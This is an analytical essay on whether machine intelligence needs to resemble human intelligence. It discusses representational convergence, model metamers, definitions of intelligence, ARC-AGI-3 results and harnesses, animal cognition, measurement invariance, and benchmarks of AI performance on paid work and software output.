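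"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why the representations of different neural networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can represent more rules, which makes them more likely to find the best one. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, which would lead them away from needlessly complicated ones.

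Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description. They consider a learner that makes the similarity between two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would by chance. Suppose that dogs and leads each appear in 1 per cent of moments and appear together in 0.5 per cent. By chance they would appear together in only 0.01 per cent, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The ratio is the same whether the learner counts pictures or words, so a vision model and a language model would represent dogs and leads as equally similar.

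Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the models' internal representations were more alike. They acknowledge that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that engineers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could cause the systems to converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

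Philosophers have questioned whether such agreement has anything to do with reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but objects that the events in the world are not a representation, so representations could not converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If dogs and leads always appeared together, a network's response to dogs would be equally good evidence that it represented leads. Both objections concern what the shared structure means, so they would apply even if the models agreed perfectly.

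### Stricter tests of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. On some measures, unrelated lists of numbers get a positive similarity score that rises as the lists get longer, and larger models use longer lists. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer models give 1,600 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two ten-layer models.

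To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. If the maximum score is 1 and the original score s is above the threshold, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17.

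They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that compares the overall layout of the representations, and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. It stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

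Even agreement about neighbours may not extend to fine detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that this agreement falls as the number of items grows. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a spaniel may be any other dogs. In a huge one, they are other spaniels in similar poses, and a caption may not describe the pose. Vision and language models agreed about broad classes almost as well as two models of the same type did, but agreed less about the order of items within a class.

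The evidence on recent models conflicts. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the original trend does not continue for them, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it does if the captions are clean and informative enough. But better captions don't remove the whole difference between vision and language models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, the benefit of richer captions levelled off well before the longest ones, and both papers found that a vision model and a language model agree less than two models of the same type. So far, the evidence supports partial convergence on which things are broadly alike, but not convergence on a single model of reality.

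*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the hypothesis is right, and larger and better models approach an ideal representation that brains share, they should also match brain activity more closely. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found limited support for this prediction. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights matched the brain responses of people reading stories better than one with 1.5 billion, but models with 7 and 14 billion did no better than the one with 3 billion. The larger models may have reached the limit of what the recordings can reveal, or their further improvement may have had little to do with how brains represent language.

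### Model metamers

The comparisons so far used ordinary sentences, pictures and sounds. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created unusual ones to find out what a network ignores. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces almost the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound, although the two may look or sound completely different. For an image, the method is:

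1. Show the network a natural image x₀ and record the activations f(x₀) at one layer.
2. Start again with an image x made of random noise.
3. Change the pixels of x by one step of gradient descent, with the network's weights held fixed, to reduce the difference between f(x) and f(x₀).
4. Repeat until the activations nearly match.

The networks that Feather and colleagues studied pass information only forwards, so two stimuli that match at one layer also match at every later layer, including the final output. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random natural stimuli match each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the original.

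If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. In each experiment, about 20 people assigned images to one of 16 categories, such as types of animal or object. They recognised metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the originals. But metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and for all ten standard vision networks people's accuracy on these fell close to chance (about 6 per cent). The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, when people had to identify a word from a list of 793.

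Feather and colleagues tried several ways of making the networks more like humans. Training without category labels, which is closer to how animals learn, didn't solve the problem, and neither did training that made networks rely less on texture. Adversarial training helped substantially. It teaches the network to answer correctly when training images have been slightly altered to cause errors. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

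This was hard to predict from the models' brain-prediction scores. Three of the first five vision networks tested ranked first, second and fourth on a standard brain-prediction benchmark at the time. Across 26 vision models, the scores did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers, after correction for multiple comparisons.

A network can have both a high brain score and an unrecognisable metamer. Suppose an image has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in natural images, like the shadow and the label on the chest scans. If a network's activation is x₁ + x₂ and a brain area's response is x₁, halving the activation predicts the response perfectly for every natural image. But an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 produces the same activation as a natural image with x₁ = x₂ = 1, while the brain area's response is 0 instead of 1.

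Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard vision network. The better other networks recognised a set of metamers, the better people did too. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between machines and people. Unrecognisable metamers don't prove that machines have an alien kind of intelligence, because by the same reasoning the networks would be alien to one another.

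Individual people might have such quirks too, but nobody can check in the same way, because the method requires access to all the activations and weights. *MAME* describes a later method that uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of the quirks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. They also note that passing the test proves little, since a system that merely copied its input would pass. Their experiments tested vision and hearing networks available by 2023, so they are not direct evidence about current language models.

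### Why similar representations don't imply similar learning

A statistical learning model determines how a learner arrives at its representations. Agreement between two learners' representations is evidence that they share a learning model only if learners with different models would be less likely to agree. Huh and colleagues give reasons to think that learners with different models will agree anyway, because they learn about the same world. The stronger these reasons are, the less we can infer from agreement about how either learner learned.

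Another reason for language models to resemble people is that people wrote their training text. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlations with brain activity persist under new measures of similarity but are specific to models trained on human language. This counters the suspicion that any large network would match a brain if fitted flexibly enough, and suggests that much of the match comes from the data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from seven models and brain recordings in three languages. Models trained mainly on one language matched brain responses less well in other languages, especially towards the front of the brain.

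Disagreement between representations is also hard to interpret. D'Amour and colleagues showed that different random starting weights can be enough to make networks diverge on unfamiliar cases, so an unrecognisable metamer may result from chance in one training run rather than from a difference in the learning model.

If learners with different biases and objectives come to represent the world in similar ways, a machine can acquire some of what people know without learning the way people do. Such convergence would count against the practical claim but wouldn't affect the definitional one. The agreement found so far is too partial to be strong evidence.

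Experiments that change a model can show more than correlations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to match brain recordings less well became worse at language, while models trained to match them better improved. This is good evidence that the match involves information the models use. But removing information about word meanings would harm any system that relied on it, however the system had learned it.

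Comparing representations during training is a more direct way to study learning. Hadidi and colleagues cite a study by Caucheteux and King, which found that as a model gets better at predicting the next word, its match with the brain can eventually stop improving. To test whether children and networks acquire their representations in the same order, researchers would need to record children's brains as they learned a language and compare the recordings with the representations of a network learning from the same words.

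## Definitions and tests of intelligence that do not require human-likeness

Comparisons of errors, training and representations show how closely a machine resembles people, but not whether a machine very unlike people is intelligent. Alan Turing noticed this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced his test. He observed that a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. It may be just as unfair to ask a machine to pass for a man, since machines might do "something which ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the imitation game well.

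That reply makes the test one-sided, because passing counts in a machine's favour but failing doesn't count against it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, although the correct sum is 105,721. A machine that gave the correct sum instantly would do worse at the game despite being better at arithmetic.

Turing's remark anticipates the counterpoint to the argument about human learning, since it allows that a process quite unlike ours could still count as thinking. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, which fairly describes today's neural networks. But he offered no way to recognise thinking in a machine that failed his test. Doing so requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people.

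### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in 2007. After collecting dozens of definitions from psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers, they summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, as in Solomonoff's prior. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024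 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Υ(π), the agent's intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

The formula doesn't refer to brains, language or how the agent learned, so a person, an octopus and a language model could all have a score. In practice nobody can calculate these scores, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on the programming language, or reference machine, in which we measure the length of programs. Suppose environment A has a 10-bit program and environment B a 20-bit program in one language, and the reverse is true in another. One agent earns 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, and a second earns 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. If we count only these two environments, the first agent is about three times as intelligent as the second in the first language and about a third as intelligent in the other.

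A learner predicting a stream of data can overcome a poor choice of language if it sees enough data. The score here can't be corrected that way, because it is a fixed sum and no further evidence arrives to adjust the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish it looks to us, some universal language puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had recommended a simple, natural one. But someone has to decide which languages count as natural, and if we choose one because it makes ordinary objects and events easy to describe, the weights will again reflect our own assumptions.

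### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, brought human assumptions in deliberately. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence by itself, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. A chess program may beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knew at the start) and its experience (what it has met since). Leaving out some weights, each task contributes an amount proportional to

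difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

where the difficulty reflects how far the test cases go beyond what the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and one used 10 units of prior knowledge and 10 of experience while the other used 10 and 990, the first gets 50 times as much credit.

Chollet's definition gives a better answer to the *Nature* commentary's example of the chess masters than the commentary does. The master who took one year and the master who took ten have the same skill, but by this definition they don't show the same intelligence.

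The definition needs an estimate of what each system knew beforehand, which is hard to get for a person and harder for a language model. Chollet therefore wrote a test that requires as little prior knowledge as possible, and only knowledge that every human test-taker has. He drew on work by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others on "core knowledge", which infants have at birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, agents pursue goals, small collections can be counted, and shapes have symmetries and insides. In his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test requires no words and no facts learned at school.

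Core knowledge makes the comparison fairer, since a test that relied on English proverbs would favour anyone who had read a lot of English. It also makes humans the standard. An intelligent creature that lived in a fluid and never met a solid object might do terribly on ARC but learn very quickly in its own environment. Chollet accepted this. He thought a measure of general intelligence has to say which range of tasks it covers, and that the human range is the sensible choice. Wolpert's theorem supports him up to a point, because no learner does well across all possible tasks and a test has to sample from some range of them.

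But a test can set its tasks by a human standard without requiring a human process. ARC tests whether the solver can use the idea of an object, regardless of whether that idea came from evolution, infancy or trillions of words of text. A machine could get full marks without satisfying the definitional claim.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs three generations of the test. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaced still grids with small turn-based games. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan a way to win.

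The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so the baseline is stricter than a typical person's performance.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The later scores come from two ARC Prize sources, its analysis of Astra and *Results*, a running list of scores on its tests.

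| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not stated |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
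| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. The list's figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 per cent, which matches the adapter result, so it would be a mistake to compare the autumn scores with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Many people made a similar mistake in September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the other harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to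 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise for two months.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed.

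The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game doesn't lose their train of thought after every move and have to rebuild it from notes. The low scores of early 2026 were therefore partly, but not entirely, a case of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, since Astra did far better than its predecessor under the same restriction. Reasoning effort also mattered much less once the model could remember. Across different effort levels, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. ARC Prize still thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

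The number of actions is more relevant to Chollet's definition than the number of games solved, because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra, using the adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. This is good evidence against the view that a learner with a different statistical learning model must always need more experience than a person in an unfamiliar setting.

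It is an incomplete measure of efficiency because the count starts at the first move and leaves out everything the model learned in training, including any practice on similar games, which Chollet's denominator would include. Comparisons of energy and money also favour humans. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, and it estimates that the electricity equivalent of running a brain for that long costs less than a tenth of a cent.

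Astra also worked in a way that few human players would. It invented a compact, code-like notation for object positions and the order of its planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver to play a maze game. It then added modules for combat and the guards' patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize points out that its human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so that set-up tests the model together with its tools.

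The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it is "not claiming" that Astra meets this definition. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with, and the November results illustrate the difference. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays anecdotal reports from users that the first model to score 100 per cent stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeated steps in a loop. On one index of coding ability, the model scored the same as GPT-6 Astra.

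### Crows and octopuses

Several kinds of animals are intelligent but have nervous systems different from ours. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews evidence that corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. Corvid brains lack the layered cortex that mammals have.

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave two captive New Caledonian crows, Betty and Abel, a straight piece of garden wire. A small bucket with a handle held food at the bottom of an upright tube, out of reach of their beaks. Nobody had trained either bird to bend wire. In nine of ten valid trials Betty bent the wire into a hook and used it to lift out the bucket. Abel got the food once, using the straight wire.

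Many people took this as sudden insight. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that crows caught in the wild bent plant stems while making ordinary tools. Betty may have been applying a habit of her species to a new material, which is still impressive but requires less invention. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had underestimated her priors. Similarly, Pothos and Widdows say that we don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, since evolution gave nearly all pigeons that ability.

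The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto (1992) trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, rewarding the right choice with food and punishing the wrong one with a mild shock. Other octopuses watched from a neighbouring tank while a trained animal made its choice four times. When the watchers faced the two balls, with no reward or punishment, they consistently attacked the colour they had seen attacked. They also learned faster than the trained animals had.

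The result surprised biologists because octopuses live mostly alone and have little obvious use for learning from one another. But the process may be simple, since seeing another octopus attack something red might just make red things more attractive, without the observer understanding what the other animal was trying to do.

Animals like these make it hard to argue that intelligence in the broad sense requires a human brain or childhood. Pothos and Widdows go further and argue that animals have every ingredient of the greatest human achievements except complex language, so human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that of many other species. Their argument depends on treating a crow's inventiveness and a physicist's as the same ingredient, which a critic could reject.

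The analogy between animals and machines also has limits. Crows and octopuses evolved, have bodies to keep alive and learn from the consequences of their own actions. A philosopher who thinks intelligence requires these things can call both animals intelligent and still deny that a language model is. The evidence also differs, because a language model may have read a description of how to bend a hook, while a crow has not. Animal behaviour is therefore often easier to interpret than a model's, even though the model can produce explanations in English.

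### When the same score means different things

Psychologists have a name for the condition that a test must meet before anyone can compare scores from two populations. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. If x is the result, η the ability and g the group, this means

P(x | η, g) = P(x | η)

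In the simplest model of a test, the expected score is a + bη, where η is ability, a is the expected score at zero ability, and b is the number of points each unit of ability adds. Invariance requires a and b to be the same in the two groups being compared. Suppose that a is 20 and b is 10 for people, so a person who scores 70 has an ability of 5. Suppose also that b is 10 for a language model, but its a is 50 because it saw many of the questions in training. If the model also scores 70, its ability is only 2.

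Researchers look for such problems by matching members of the two groups on their total scores and comparing their answers to each question. An English vocabulary test might include the word "edifice", which Spanish speakers can guess from *edificio*. If they do much better on that question than English speakers with the same total, the question is measuring their Spanish as well as their English vocabulary. The method depends on having enough other questions that work the same way for everyone. If the whole test is easier for one group for a reason unrelated to what it is meant to measure, the totals can't be used to match people.

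All of this is harder with models. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that tests for people contain unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. She says GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A raised value of *a* would produce this pattern. Models are also hard to study as a population, because ten versions of one company's model are much less independent than ten people, and running the same model a thousand times still tests only one individual.

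A deeper failure occurs when the questions don't all measure the same thing in the second population. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence and why a bar exam can indicate many legal skills that it doesn't test. The same skills may not go together in models. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5 per cent on the first ARC test, 81.7 per cent on the second and 2.55 per cent on the third. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5, 93.8 and 97.72 per cent. The models are almost equal on the first test but about 95 percentage points apart on the third, though differences between harnesses might account for some of the gap.

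Researchers can check whether the same score is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a human by testing for measurement invariance. The score is weaker evidence to the extent that invariance fails in the machine's favour. Invariance can also fail to the machine's disadvantage. The Standard harness lowered Astra's score for reasons that had more to do with memory than with working out the rules of a game, so the result understated the model's ability.

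### Uneven abilities

Mitchell calls it "jagged intelligence" when a system does extremely well on some problems but fails on others that look similar or easier. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details. In another study, a network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because doctors had more often measured malignant lesions.

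She attributes the unevenness to how the models learn. People actively seek information, have bodies and care about consequences, while a language model passively predicts tokens. She concludes that any models of the world these systems have "are not like ours". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in 2025, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

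Her examples support the conclusion better than they support the explanation. None of the studies gave a model a body or a sense of consequences and then checked whether it stopped making such mistakes. The examples are also older than the essay, which appeared in June 2026, and later results on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason not to assume Sutskever's remark still applies everywhere, though the complaints about GPT-6.2 suggest that performance is still uneven.

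"Jagged" describes two kinds of unevenness in a system's abilities. A system that proves theorems but miscounts objects in a picture looks uneven because people find counting easier. People would look just as uneven compared with a machine, since they recognise a friend's face in bad light but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. This kind of unevenness shows only that the system's profile isn't human. A system that solves a problem but fails when somebody adds an irrelevant clause has a defect by any standard, because the problem is still the same. This second kind bears on intelligence in the broad sense, and testers can measure it without using people as a reference, by varying the wording and counting how often the answer changes.

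Mitchell accepts that AI systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some fields even though their intelligence isn't human, which is close to the counterpoint. She advises borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists spend years learning to design control experiments because their subjects may succeed for the wrong reasons.

### Moving the bar

An old complaint about critics who keep finding new failures is that they stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 blog post, observes that fifty years earlier few people would have said that something could play chess without being intelligent. It says that people dismissed chess as just a game with well-defined rules after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and called it a parlour trick when IBM's Watson won the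 quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The post also lists things that AI supposedly couldn't do in 2021, such as saying what a man ate if he ordered a steak in a restaurant and left a big tip. By 2024 GPT-4 got most such questions right, and the post adds that "steak" is only the most likely answer, since the man might have sent it back and had fish instead.

In the 2023 post *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why*, Carpenter calls ChatGPT "a form of general intelligence", though not the equivalent of a person. He says that any tighter definition either excludes some humans or reserves intelligence for "human meat". Chollet's definition is a counterexample, since it is tighter than Carpenter's but neither excludes some humans nor reserves intelligence for them.

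It can be reasonable to change one's mind about a test. Success at chess is evidence of general intelligence only if a player without general intelligence would be unlikely to succeed. Before strong chess computers existed, the only good players were people, who could also hold a conversation and learn a new game. Machines such as Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence. The test had therefore never been as informative about machines as it seemed. It may still be informative about people, and this difference between people and machines is another failure of measurement invariance.

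Revising a standard for intelligence is unfair when the only reason is that a machine met it. Arguing that a task doesn't take intelligence because a machine can do it presupposes that machines aren't intelligent, and the same argument could dismiss any result. A critic needs an independent reason, such as an account of how the machine succeeded without the ability in question, or a closely related task on which it fails. It also helps to state in advance what success would and wouldn't show. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its earlier position. It also made its prediction about action efficiency public, which allowed others to check it, and the prediction turned out to be wrong.

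The 2024 post treats the matter as partly a question of usage, since speakers of a language can decide together what "intelligent" will mean. Turing had refused to settle his question that way because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. A change in usage could make it correct to call a language model intelligent, but it wouldn't change how the model learns or what it can do.

No test score can refute the definitional claim, so someone who holds it doesn't need to change the standard when a machine passes a test. But they also can't cite a machine's low scores as support for the claim, unless the errors show that the machine learns differently from humans.

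## Deployed systems: usefulness and risk without human-likeness

A company that gives a job to a machine doesn't need to know whether the machine has human-like intelligence. Suppose a good result is worth V to the company, a bad one costs it L, and running the system and checking its work costs c. If the system produces a good result with probability p, the company can expect to gain

pV − (1 − p)L − c

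If a job is worth $100, a bad result loses $300, and running the system and checking its work costs $10, the company comes out ahead on average when p, the probability of a good result, is above 77.5 per cent. The formula doesn't include how the system learned to do the job.

The same is true of harm, which depends on what a system can do, what it has access to and how it behaves. A program that can break into other computers can't do so from a machine that isn't connected to them, and even on a connected machine it does no damage unless it runs an attack. A computer worm with no intelligence can still block access to a hospital's records.

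How a system learned still matters indirectly, because the company has to estimate p before it can use the formula. People base these estimates mostly on experience with other people, so they may be wrong about a system that generalises differently.

### Defining general AI by paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance relative to humans, so a system that learned from trillions of words would qualify on the same terms as one that learned the way a child does.

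The definition also differs from intelligence in the broad sense. Thousands of narrow programs, one for each occupation, could together meet it without being able to learn anything new. A brilliant castaway does no economically valuable work but is still intelligent. The threshold also changes with the economy. If machines do bookkeeping for almost nothing, employers will pay little for it, and more of people's paid work will be work that machines can't do.

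OpenAI now seems to rely less on the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes chief executive Sam Altman's newer statement of principles as less about AGI and more about power and the present. The old definition is still useful because it suggests an obvious test, which is to give the systems paid work and see whether the results are good enough.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

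*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built at OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that represent their work, and graders compare a model's result with a human expert's. The best 2025 models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and it improved when the models had more time to reason and more background on the task.

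The company Artificial Analysis has adapted the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, and rates models on them with the Elo system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 led this ranking in July 2026 with 1,861 points, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it should win about 44 per cent of comparisons with the older model.

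Astra had scored far higher than Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but that advantage didn't carry over to these office tasks. Astra may have stopped work too early, since it took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting while Sol took 45. The ratings compare models only with one another, so a model can lead the ranking without matching a human expert.

The Remote Labor Index directly compares machines with people. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took real projects from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Human evaluators decide whether the machine's work is at least as good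 as what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Less than eight months later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. It values the projects at $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

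The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent the full amount every time and 15.8 per cent of its attempts succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), excluding the cost of checking. That is more than the average professional charged. But a client who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 would complete could assign it only those and pay at most $150 for each. The true costs are lower because many projects didn't use the whole budget, but the example shows that a system's usefulness depends heavily on how well people can predict its successes.

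A project's length does little to help with that prediction. For people, a project that takes a professional 50 hours is usually harder than one that takes five, but on this index the models' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models can produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that a skilled professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

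Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect systems to become more useful in practice as they improve on both tests, but they warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the site measurements look wrong and deal with the builder. So a perfect score would not show that a system could do an architect's whole job.

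### Where the gains stall in software

Software development provides better evidence about whole jobs, because companies have used AI for it longest and keep detailed records. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

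Other things changed at the company during those months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same at that time. If one developer's output rises by 50 per cent after they adopt AI while the colleagues' output rises by 20 per cent, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a rise of 25 per cent.

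By this method, their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and grew further with accumulated use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The simplest comparison gave an average adoption effect of 42 per cent. Two stricter versions, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these versions understate an effect that grows over time.

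Although a target like this one encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces, the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, where it could have been chance. The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending, so the study treats its results as an upper bound for the industry. By April 2026, spending on the main tool had reached $856 per developer per month.

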